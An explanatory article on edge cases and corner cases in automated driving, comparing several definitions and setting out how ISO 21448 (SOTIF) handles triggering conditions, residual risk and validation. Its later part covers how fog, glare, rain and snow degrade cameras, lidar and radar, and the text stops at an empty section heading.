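# Edge cases and corner cases in automated driving validation, and how ISO 21448 treats performance limits

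## What are edge cases and corner cases in automated driving?

Edge cases and corner cases are road situations that an automated vehicle may handle badly because they are rare, because its designers did not foresee them, or because its software learned from too few examples of them. Both terms come from software testing, where an edge case is an input at the extreme of its range and a corner case combines two or more such inputs. A vehicle can cause harm in these situations even when all its parts are working. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, and engineers who apply it look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness in the system.

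Neither "edge case" nor "corner case" has an agreed definition. ARCADE's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), a board of notes from a European workshop, includes a request to clarify whether corner, edge and critical cases are synonyms. People who define the terms carefully use them to mean different things.

### The system and its limits

Most of the basic terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as *J3016*. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, which includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. The hardware and software that do this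 are called the automated driving system (ADS). The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may offer level 2 in town and level 3 in a motorway jam.

At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request when the system cannot continue driving. At levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which means a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

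Designers build most systems for a limited set of conditions, the operational design domain (ODD), which may restrict roads, speeds, hours and weather. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Conditions can also move outside the ODD during a trip. In another example, a level 3 system that needs visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where they have faded, and keeps driving by using its map or the vehicle ahead. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system prompts the human to take over.

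Engineers usually divide an ADS into sensing, planning and acting. Sensors and perception software build a picture of the road, other software predicts what people and vehicles will do and chooses a path, and controllers turn that path into steering and braking. Problems can start at any stage. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) sort edge cases by stage into perception-related ones, such as an object the software does not recognise, and trajectory-related ones, which arise in prediction, planning or control.

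Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them is safe enough on real roads. A car can satisfy every requirement and still be dangerous in a situation that none of them covers. In a footnote to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) say they think a complete set of requirements is impossible for the higher levels of automation. If they are right, edge cases are mainly a problem for validation, because verification cannot reveal that a requirement is missing.

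### From a sentence to a test

Engineers describe what a vehicle may encounter as scenarios. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a scene is a snapshot of traffic, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes in which the road users act. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail for scenarios, which many later authors have adopted. A functional scenario is written in plain language so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, if possible with a probability distribution and conditions that link parameters. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. The example below shows a cut-in on a wet motorway at all three levels, with invented but plausible figures.

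| Level | Cut-in on a wet motorway |
|---|---|
| Functional | An automated car is overtaking in the left lane of a wet two-lane motorway. A slower car pulls out from the right lane, close in front of it. |
| Logical | Automated car's speed: 80–130 km/h. Other car's speed: 60–110 km/h, and always lower than the automated car's. Gap when the other car enters the lane: 10–60 m. Duration of its lane change: 2–6 s. Lane width: 3.5–3.75 m. Friction coefficient between tyre and road: 0.4–0.7. |
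| Concrete | 120 km/h; 80 km/h; 25 m; 3 s; 3.6 m; 0.5. |

With the concrete values, the automated car closes on the other at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. If a second passes before its brakes act and the other car holds its speed, the initial 25 m gap shrinks to 13.9 m. Losing 11.1 m/s within that distance takes a deceleration of 11.1² / (2 × 13.9), or about 4.4 m/s². A wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows about 4.9 m/s², so the cars just miss each other. With an initial gap of 20 m, the necessary deceleration rises to 6.9 m/s², which is possible on dry tarmac, with a coefficient around 0.8, but not on the wet road. The car can therefore cope with either the shorter gap or the wet road alone, but it crashes when the two coincide.

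To turn a concrete scenario into a test case, an engineer has to add the behaviour expected of the vehicle. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) resolves some ambiguity in the word "concrete" by separating scenarios that fix a set of attributes from scenarios that fix whole trajectories. The figures above fix only attributes, so the other car could follow many different paths consistent with them.

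The larger difficulty is the number of concrete scenarios. *SceML* (2021), which works through a similar example of a car turning right across a cyclist's path, notes that this number grows with the number of variables and the fineness of the steps. Ten values for each of the cut-in's six parameters already give a million combinations, and a regular grid can still miss more critical ones between its points. All million are also variations on the same one-sentence description, so they won't include a car that pulls out while shedding its load unless someone has written that into the description.

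### Rarity, surprise or missing data

The simplest definitions depend on the number of parameters involved. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. A road with almost no grip would be an edge case under these definitions, and the short gap on a wet road would be a corner case if it were rare enough.

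In January 2020, BSI still required both edge cases and corner cases to challenge the system's capabilities. By June it had dropped that requirement and defined them only by rarity. An engineer can now apply the definitions without knowing anything about the vehicle. This suits a catalogue meant for several manufacturers, but the catalogue may fill up with rare values that cause no vehicle any difficulty. The definitions are also ambiguous about what must be rare. The corner-case entry requires the combination to be rare, whereas a note to the 2022 edge-case entry refers to a combination of rare values. Ordinary conditions that rarely occur together fit the corner-case entry but do not obviously fit the note.

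Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the vehicle can handle it reasonably and safely. They judge rarity across a fleet, because a situation that one motorist might never see in a lifetime can occur every week once thousands of vehicles are on the road. An edge case must also have escaped the design process, so they deliberately stop counting a situation as an edge case once engineers have found it and dealt with it.

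Corner cases, in their account, are combinations of normal operating conditions, and many are harmless. One example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. If the system handles this without special design work, it is only a corner case. A combination becomes an edge case only if it is infrequent and has an effect that the separate conditions lack. Which cases remain after development therefore depends on the ODD, the test plan and which combinations happened to occur during trials.

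The ARCADE board has a draft from a United Nations working group that repeats much of this wording. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a version that adds novelty to rarity, because something new may be common as soon as it appears, as e-scooters were in some cities. They also warn against treating "anomaly" as a synonym. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly, but it poses no difficulty for the vehicle. High speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend may each be normal in the data and still be dangerous together.

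Koopman (2026) later went further in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, counting as an edge case anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. The situation need not be extreme either. Software trained on dry roads and wet roads may not respond well to a damp one, which lies between the two. He adds that if an automated vehicle makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case.

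That last step seems too strong. A planner may contain a badly chosen rule that no amount of data would reveal as a gap in training, and Koopman himself notes that more training sometimes fails to fix a problem, citing a reported attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. But unlike the older definitions, the core of this one locates rarity in the data the system learned from, where an engineer can look for it.

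Researchers in machine learning have tried to make the same idea exact. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, write x for what a sensor records, y for its correct label and P for the distribution of the training data. A new observation is then a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

One distinction is between semantic and co-variate corner cases. In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar appears in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an aeroplane on a street. In a co-variate corner case, the whole input changes but the objects in it stay familiar, as when fog comes down. Such examples stop being corner cases once they are added to the training set.

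Schmidt and colleagues' complaint about earlier lists of examples is fair. One list classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's level 3 systems work only in traffic jams. But the formula also has a problem. No two street photographs are identical, so taken literally, it gives nearly every new image a probability close to zero. It therefore needs a measure of similarity. For the co-variate type, Schmidt and colleagues use distances between a network's internal representations of images, or the network's uncertainty. A different measure or threshold would give different corner cases.

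A rival approach in machine learning starts from expected error. It multiplies the model's loss ℓ, a number for how wrong its output is, by a weight w for how much the observation matters to the task, and calls x a corner case when the expected product exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

E[w(x, y, c) · ℓ(h(x), y)] > τ.

Here h(x) is the model's output and c is the context, such as the distance to an object or the ODD. A cyclist three metres ahead gets a much larger weight than one two streets away. The weighting accounts for danger, which probability alone does not, but somebody has to choose the weight and the threshold.

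In a workable convention drawn from several existing definitions, an edge case is a rare or under-represented situation that needs specific attention in design, and a corner case is a rare combination of conditions that may each be ordinary. A situation can be both an edge case and a corner case.

### Four situations under five definitions

The disagreements are easier to see with particular situations. The verdicts below follow from applying each definition as it stands.

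| Situation | BSI | Koopman, Kane and Black | Koopman (2026) | Schmidt and colleagues | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain outside the ODD | Edge case, if rain that heavy is rare | No, once designers have planned for it | Yes, if training data came only from within the ODD | Yes (co-variate), if training had no such rain | Depends on whether the weight covers conditions outside the ODD |
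| Iced road, low sun, pedestrian | Corner case | Corner case; edge case only if the combination has a new effect | Yes, if the combination is missing from training | Yes, if the scene as a whole looks unlike the training images | Yes, if the model is likely to miss the pedestrian |
| Worker holding a stop sign | Neither, unless the sign's mounting is a parameter with a rare value | Yes, if infrequent and overlooked in design | Yes, if hand-held signs are scarce in training | Depends on how far the model relies on where objects appear | Yes, if the model is likely to misread the situation |
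| Person in yellow rainwear | Neither; yellow is common in the rain | Doubtful: a gap in training, but hardly rare | Yes, if training lacked such clothing | Yes in spirit; the formula depends on the labels | Yes, if the person is close and the model is likely to miss them |

Restricting an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can reduce the risk of it meeting a flooded road, but cannot eliminate it. Waymo filed a recall on 30 April 2026 after one of its robotaxis entered an impassable flooded road in San Antonio, the Miami Herald reported. The software could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Ten days before the filing, according to the recall report as quoted by EVwire, Waymo had begun to exclude more of the conditions that raise the risk of meeting such a road. Koopman, Kane and Black hold that a situation can stop being an edge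 case once it is planned for in this way. However, a storm can still start during a trip, and failing to notice that the road ahead is now outside the ODD would be a new edge case.

Every object in the stop sign example is familiar, and Koopman points out that any respectable training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian is leaning on it, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The software may label every object correctly and still do the wrong thing. Definitions based on parameter values are of little help here, because someone must first realise that how the sign is held matters.

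The definitions differ most on yellow rainwear. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yet yellow coats are common in wet weather. Koopman, Kane and Black allow that an edge case may look unremarkable to a human, and give light haze as an example, but this is hard to reconcile with their requirement that edge cases be rare. Schmidt and colleagues want semantic corner cases to include unfamiliar variants of known categories, but their formula for these cases requires a label with almost no probability in the training data, and "person" is one of the most common labels.

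### What the choice of definition decides

A developer who follows BSI will test extreme values and unusual combinations of the known parameters, mostly in simulation. These tests would find the cut-in with the short gap on a wet road, but probably never the yellow coat, because few people would think to vary the colour of a pedestrian's clothes. A developer who works from training data will instead look for what the data lack, and might find the coat early but could overlook a dangerous cut-in whose elements all resemble the training data.

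The choice of definition also determines whether two companies can share a list of edge cases. One participant in the ARCADE workshop noted that an edge case for one vehicle model may not be one for another. This must be true under any definition tied to training data, because companies train on different data. Regulators who want a common set of tests therefore have reason to prefer BSI's approach, even though such tests do not examine the gaps specific to each system.

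Koopman complains that companies' public relations too often use "edge case" to deflect attention from an embarrassing incident, as if rarity made it unimportant. A definition based on frequency makes this easier. Under his own definition, calling an incident an edge case amounts to admitting that the company's training data had a gap. He is right that frequency is the wrong thing to argue about when lives are at stake. Risk also depends on severity, and a near miss that hurt nobody may differ from a fatal crash only by luck.

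### Why rare events can add up

A rare situation may belong to a very large family of rare situations. A distribution has a heavy tail when its unlikely events together carry too much weight to ignore. Koopman uses lottery tickets to explain why data collection misses such events. Someone who studies a million tickets will almost certainly see no grand prize, even though the prize is why people buy tickets. Similarly, most miles driven contain no severe crash, but the few that do matter most.

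Suppose engineers rank every kind of problem by how often it occurs and fix the most frequent first. If the tail of this ranking is light, the remaining kinds are rare even when added together, and each fix brings the vehicle noticeably closer to being safe. If the tail is heavy, so many kinds remain that a vehicle keeps running into one or another, although it will probably never meet any particular one. Fixing a hundred kinds that each occur once in ten years of driving then changes little if a hundred thousand similar ones are left. This is why Koopman, Kane and Black warn that fixing edge cases as they arrive might not improve safety appreciably.

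New rare situations can also join the tail when new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets or a company expands to a city with different weather and driving habits. Koopman expects open roads to have a heavy tail, but in his essay he argues this from examples and does not measure it. He also thinks the industry has conceded the point in practice, because robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help vehicles when the software cannot decide what to do.

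## How does ISO 21448 treat the limits of a system that has not failed?

Carmakers already had a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for example because a chip breaks or a programming error makes the software depart from its specification. The standard assumes that the function is safe as long as the system works as specified.

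For a car that brakes by itself, this assumption can be wrong. The camera and its software may perform as specified, yet the car may still brake hard on an open motorway because the software has mistaken a road sign for another vehicle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers such cases in ISO 21448. The standard addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. ISO 21448 keeps the definitions of risk and safety from ISO 26262, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes, and adds a source of risk that the older standard leaves out.

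### Where ISO 26262 stops

ISO concedes that an engineer could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but separates the two because they need different remedies. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), the preliminary version of the standard, gives the example of automatic emergency braking. A developer may limit how hard the system can brake, so that a false alarm does less damage. The limit is part of the intended behaviour, and the developer assesses its effects under ISO 21448. If the limiter breaks and lets the car brake harder, ISO 26262 covers that failure.

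The two standards also screen hazards differently. ISO 26262 combines severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm) into a safety rating from A to D, or "QM" (quality management) if the risk is too low to need one. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out at this stage. A hazardous behaviour remains under consideration if it can cause any harm and people cannot generally control it.

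Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that engineers wrongly treat QM components as irrelevant to SOTIF. Their example is a level 2 feature that allows hands-off driving on suitable roads. If the perception software misjudges a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel when they need to steer. The feature was rated QM under ISO 26262, yet the ISO 21448 analysis found that the error could cause severe injury and that drivers could not always prevent it. ISO 26262 rates this combination of severity and controllability as QM only when exposure is low. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk was too high, so their example shows that a feature rated QM can still be hazardous, but not how often this happens.

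Several other dangers fall outside ISO 21448. Cyberattacks come under ISO/SAE 21434, and eye injuries from a lidar's laser come under standards such as IEC 60825. The standard also excludes systems with well-established tests, such as airbags. It excludes deliberate abuse too, and a 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Remote assistance is in scope if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

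### Triggering conditions instead of edge cases

ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but "edge case" and "corner case" are not among them. It instead uses "triggering condition", which means a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The definition does not depend on rarity, so a scene that occurs once in a million trips is not a triggering condition if the vehicle handles it safely. Low sun is one if it makes the car fail to detect pedestrians, even though it shines into the camera on every clear evening.

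This avoids the argument over frequency that most definitions of an edge case raise, but it means that triggering conditions can only be identified for a particular system. ISO therefore uses "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that the condition can set off the reaction.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a model of errors in AI-based driving systems, treats a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions. If a detector misses an object, the combination includes the object and whatever made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The icy road, low sun and pedestrian in Koopman, Kane and Black's example would form a single triggering condition if the vehicle could not handle them together.

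### The chain from road sign to injury

ISO illustrates the term with the misread road sign. The table follows that example through the standard's causal model, with some details filled in.

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The condition that activates a weakness | A motorway sign looks like the back of a vehicle from a certain angle |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness, in specification or technical capability | The software cannot reliably tell such signs from vehicles |
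| Output insufficiency | What one element gets wrong as a result | The perception software reports a vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does | The car brakes hard without cause |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm | The car slows suddenly in front of other traffic |
| Hazardous event | The hazard in a scenario where it can do harm | Another car is following closely |
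| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health | The following car hits the first, and its driver is hurt |

On an empty road, the last two steps in the chain don't occur because no vehicle is behind to hit the car. The sign is still a triggering condition because it has caused hazardous behaviour.

The weakness in the example is a performance insufficiency, the kind that comes from limited sensor range, computing power or accuracy. An insufficiency of specification needs a different remedy. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification does not mention, so the system cannot process it properly. The road worker holding a stop sign, from Koopman's essay, could be a similar case, where the system needs a new rule rather than a sharper camera.

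One condition can start more than one chain. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a lorry with plates of ice on top. An automated car behind it has a limited view of the load and does not increase its distance. Staying that close is hazardous behaviour, although the car has done nothing unusual. If the ice then falls, a poorly specified evasive manoeuvre may send the car into a vehicle in the next lane. The first chain involves a performance insufficiency, and the second involves a gap in the specification.

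Whether a weakness is dangerous by itself depends on the design around it. If the camera can trigger the brakes alone, its tendency to mistake signs for vehicles is a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the radar must first confirm the vehicle, the same weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency, which causes unnecessary braking only when the radar is also wrong. The radar check helps less than it seems to if one large metal sign can make both sensors falsely detect a vehicle.

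Misuse can contribute to harm directly or indirectly. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, but cannot cause the behaviour itself. Examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt. When the driver is asleep, harm typically involves two functional insufficiencies. One makes the car steer wrongly, and the other prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that nobody is watching the road.

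Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. Defining it through those terms would be circular. They suggest defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A note in the standard allows an acceptance criterion to include physical thresholds, which leaves the developer to decide, for example, how hard a car has to brake before the braking counts as hazardous.

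They also point out that ISO equates the intended functionality with the specified functionality, even though what society demands, what engineers intend and what engineers specify may all differ.

### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
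| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario lies in area 3 until someone notices that the braking system misreads a certain sign. If a test drive reveals the problem, the scenario moves to area 2. It moves to area 1 once engineers have changed the software so that the car no longer brakes for the sign, or restricted the function so that the problem cannot arise. Area 2 can therefore grow during development even while the vehicle gets safer, because engineers are discovering existing problems. A repair can also create new problems. For example, software changed to ignore signs might also ignore a stationary lorry with a sign on its back.

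One objection to the diagram is that nobody can measure the area representing unknown scenarios. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) argue that the standard provides no method or metric for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. It instead offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. They conclude that manufacturers cannot tell when a system is ready for release.

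The objection was stronger against the 2019 version, which required developers to argue that areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small". Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that in the 2022 edition the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs daily. Clause 11 of the 2022 edition requires developers to show, "with sufficient confidence", that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.

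Developers can gather evidence for this without counting the scenarios. Engineers can record every unnecessary braking during test drives and estimate a rate that includes causes nobody had thought of. The estimate is reliable only if the roads are representative and the distance is long enough. If many different situations are each very rare, a test fleet may miss most of them. ISO 21448 also does not set a general level for "sufficient confidence".

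### From specification to repair: clauses 5 to 8

Clauses 5 to 13 form the working part of the standard. Developers often have to go through them more than once, because a discovery late in testing can require them to return to the design.

Clause 5 covers specification and design. For the emergency braking system, the developer would describe its operating speeds, its sensors, the maximum braking it can command and how it interacts with the driver. The description also lists known limits and a countermeasure for each. In one of ISO's examples from 2019, software identifies a skateboarder as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the skateboarder is moving too fast for someone on foot. The countermeasure is a second braking system that does not rely on the same sensing and processing.

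In clause 6, engineers identify hazards and evaluate their consequences, without yet needing to know what might cause a camera error. In ISO's 2019 example, a car brakes on a motorway for no reason and is hit from behind. The impact could injure someone, and the driver behind might not be able to brake in time. Since neither severity nor controllability is zero, the developer has to set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works in detail through an emergency braking example from an annex to the 2022 edition. In that example, the system's unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This criterion is cautious because many instances of unnecessary braking don't lead to a collision.

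Putze and colleagues see this screening as a step back from ISO 26262. It ignores exposure and reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, and ISO does not explain why that is enough. Leaving exposure out seems defensible at this stage because it keeps rare hazards on the list, which are much of the reason for having the standard. Treating a bruise and a death alike is harder to defend, although developers can later set separate criteria for different levels of severity.

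In Clause 7, engineers look for causes, namely functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. They take the camera's known weaknesses and ask which scenes would expose them. They also go through features and conditions on the road, such as signs, bridges, glare and rain, and ask how each might affect the system. ISO's 2019 list of examples includes a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. In the braking case, this work might reveal that the software misreads large signs on the outside of bends, where they appear straight ahead of the car.

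The developer then has to decide whether the system's response is acceptable. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. ISO's 2019 example of failing the second condition is a structure that always makes the car brake excessively. Suppose one commuter passes such a structure on 220 working days a year, in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each cover 15,000 km a year. The fleet drives 1.5 billion km, so the structure adds only one unnecessary braking event per 6.8 million km to the fleet average. But the commuter and whoever is driving behind face the danger every working day, which is unacceptable however low the average is.

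If the response is unacceptable, clause 8 requires changes. The developer could retrain the software on more signs, add a different type of sensor or move the camera. It could also restrict the function, for example by allowing only gentle braking until the radar confirms an obstacle. That would make false alarms less dangerous but might delay braking for a real vehicle. Clause 8 also includes handing control back to the driver. ISO's 2019 example is a snowstorm that blinds all the sensors. A level 4 vehicle would have to reach a minimal risk condition instead. After any change, the developer updates the specification and repeats the analysis.

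### From test plan to road: clauses 9 to 13

Once the design looks acceptable in analysis, clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation. The developer chooses test methods and sets validation targets, the results that would support the claim that each acceptance criterion is met. For the braking system, the plan might combine simulated signs, drives past real ones and an endurance run that must cover a specified distance without unnecessary braking. Together, the tests must cover enough of the relevant scenarios, and the developer must justify the effort assigned to each method.

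Clause 10 deals with known scenarios, including the signs on bends. Engineers first check whether the perception software still reports a vehicle, whether the decision software would brake for it, and whether the brakes deliver the requested force. They then test what the complete car does.

They also need to know how often the known hazardous scenarios occur. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that triggering conditions and dangerous surroundings are often not independent. Suppose another car is close behind 10% of the time on average, but 40% of the time near the signs that fool the camera, because those signs stand at busy junctions. An engineer who uses the average will underestimate the risk of a rear collision by a factor of four.

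The endurance run is mainly for clause 11, which covers unknown scenarios. The test cars drive ordinary roads without seeking out particular signs, and engineers may also vary scenarios at random in simulation. If a car brakes for the shadow of a bridge, the shadow becomes a known triggering condition, and the team must assess it and return to clause 8 if necessary. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending the run until the average looks better would undermine the statistics.

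Under Clause 12, reviewers check the results of the earlier clauses, and the developer argues that the residual risk is acceptable. This argument is the basis for recommending release or holding it back. For the braking system, it would have to cover both the signs on bends and the endurance run, since good results on one do not make up for bad results on the other.

Clause 13 covers the vehicle in operation. Before release, the developer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. If cars were reported to be braking for a newly introduced type of sign, the developer would reopen the risk assessment, even though the system had passed every test before release.

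The requirements behind these steps are looser than the sequence may suggest. Putze and colleagues observe that the binding "shall" statements appear only in the short list of abstract objectives at the start of each clause. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require developers to quantify risk. Two companies could therefore follow ISO 21448 with very different amounts of evidence. This flexibility is partly justified, since a parking aid and a robotaxi need different tests, but readers can learn little about safety from a claim of compliance without reading the argument behind it.

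### History and neighbouring standards

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. On 9 January 2019, ISO published the preliminary version, a 54-page "publicly available specification". It was meant mainly for emergency systems and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, with a warning that higher levels might need additional measures. It also used older terms, such as "triggering event" and "performance limitation". The first full edition, published in June 2022, has 181 pages. It covers all levels of driving automation, clarifies the causal model and adds the clause on vehicles in operation.

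Regulators soon began to rely on the standard. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the people who assess a system for approval to be competent in ISO 21448. They also report that under Germany's rules for automated vehicles, a safety assessment counts as state of the art if it complies with the standard. Some of the standard's definitions are vague, and this matters more because regulators rely on it.

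A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. *Road vehicles*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the project's start date. ISO's record for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists it at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope in that record matches the 2022 text, so there is no sign yet of a change in what the standard covers.

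ISO 26262 is also being revised. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, was a working draft in March 2026. ISO 21448 uses terms such as severity and controllability as defined in whichever edition of that vocabulary is the latest, so new definitions could change the meaning of ISO 21448 before its own second edition appears.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers topics that ISO 21448 treats only in part. According to its abstract, these include safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, system architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. If the software that misreads signs is a neural network, engineers can use ISO 21448 to identify the dangerous sign and ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for asking whether the training data contained enough signs like it.

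ISO/TS 5083 covers the overall safety of automated driving systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of it which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current level 2 systems. They warn that calculating the distance for higher levels as it is calculated for level 2 would give an infeasibly large figure. For the draft's suggestion to hold, other kinds of evidence will have to compensate for the shorter test distance.

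## What do bad weather and failing sensors do to an automated vehicle?

Bad weather can leave an automated vehicle with far less information than it needs, even when every part works. Most automated driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Rain, fog, snow, spray, darkness and low sun affect the three sensor types differently. Under ISO 21448, any of these conditions can be a triggering condition, and a sensor's limited ability to cope with it is a performance insufficiency.

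### Cameras

Camera software distinguishes objects by differences in brightness and colour. In fog, water droplets scatter some of the light travelling from an object to the lens, and they also scatter daylight into the lens from other directions. Distant objects therefore fade into a uniform grey. The contrast C of an object at distance d is

C(d) = C₀ e^(−αd),

where C₀ is its contrast close up and α, the extinction coefficient, measures how quickly the fog removes light from a beam. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light, so α is about 3/V. With a visibility of 100 m, α is 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 50 m away keeps only 22% of the usual contrast.

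Low sun overloads the camera. Above a certain amount of light, a pixel saturates and records no further detail. The sun saturates one patch of the image, while light scattered by the lens or by dirt on the windscreen spreads a bright haze over the rest. A shorter exposure reduces the glare but can turn a pedestrian in shadow into a black shape. At night there is too little light, and amplifying the weak signal also amplifies its random noise. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 cm during a 30-millisecond exposure.

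Water and dirt obscure more of the view on a small lens than on a windscreen. A raindrop that a driver would hardly notice can blur a large part of the image if it sits on a lens a few millimetres wide. Snow may also cover the lane markings and kerbs, and then even a sharp image can lack the information the software needs.

### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light and so works in the dark, but its pulses have to cross the fog twice. For an object large enough to fill the laser beam, the power P that returns from distance R is

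P(R) = K ρ e^(−2αR) / R²,

where K stands for the properties of the instrument and ρ is the reflectivity of the object.

Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark car at 200 m in clear air, where attenuation is negligible. In fog, it can detect the same car only at the distance where the returning power equals that minimum:

e^(−2αR) / R² = 1 / 200², or R e^(αR) = 200.

Fog weakens laser light at lidar wavelengths at roughly the same rate as visible light, so α is again about 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 m. This gives R ≈ 48 m, a loss of three quarters of the range in clear air. A stronger laser recovers little of that loss. Doubling the power extends the range from 200 m to 283 m in clear air, but only from 48 m to 55 m in this fog.

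The loss of range limits how fast the vehicle can safely drive. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay can stop within 200 m from about 130 km/h, but to stop within 48 m it can be going no faster than about 58 km/h. If it relied on this lidar and kept driving at motorway speed, it would hit a stationary car that it had correctly detected.

Bad weather also produces false returns. Droplets reflect part of each pulse back to the sensor, and the reflection from nearby droplets can be stronger than the one from a car further away. Snowflakes appear as isolated points in the air. The spray behind a lorry is harder to deal with because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the traffic, so the software may mistake it for a solid object and brake. Engineers can filter out scattered points, but an aggressive filter also removes the few points from a distant pedestrian.

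A smooth film of water on the road can reflect lidar pulses away from the sensor like a mirror, leaving gaps in the measured road surface. Ice or mud on the lidar's window may block a whole sector of its view.

### Radar

Automotive radar commonly operates at around 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the wavelength, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, and heavy rain weakens the signal and adds unwanted echoes. Wet snow or a film of water on the radar's cover can degrade the signal more than the rain in the air does.

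Darkness and glare don't affect radar, which also measures the relative speed of other vehicles directly. But a radar with a beam 2° wide cannot easily separate objects less than 3.5 m apart at 100 m, so it may not detect a pedestrian beside a parked van as a separate object. Radar can't read signs or tell a red light from a green one. It also has difficulty distinguishing stationary cars from bridges, sign gantries and metal drain covers, so designers are reluctant to let radar alone trigger hard braking.

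### How degraded images change the driving

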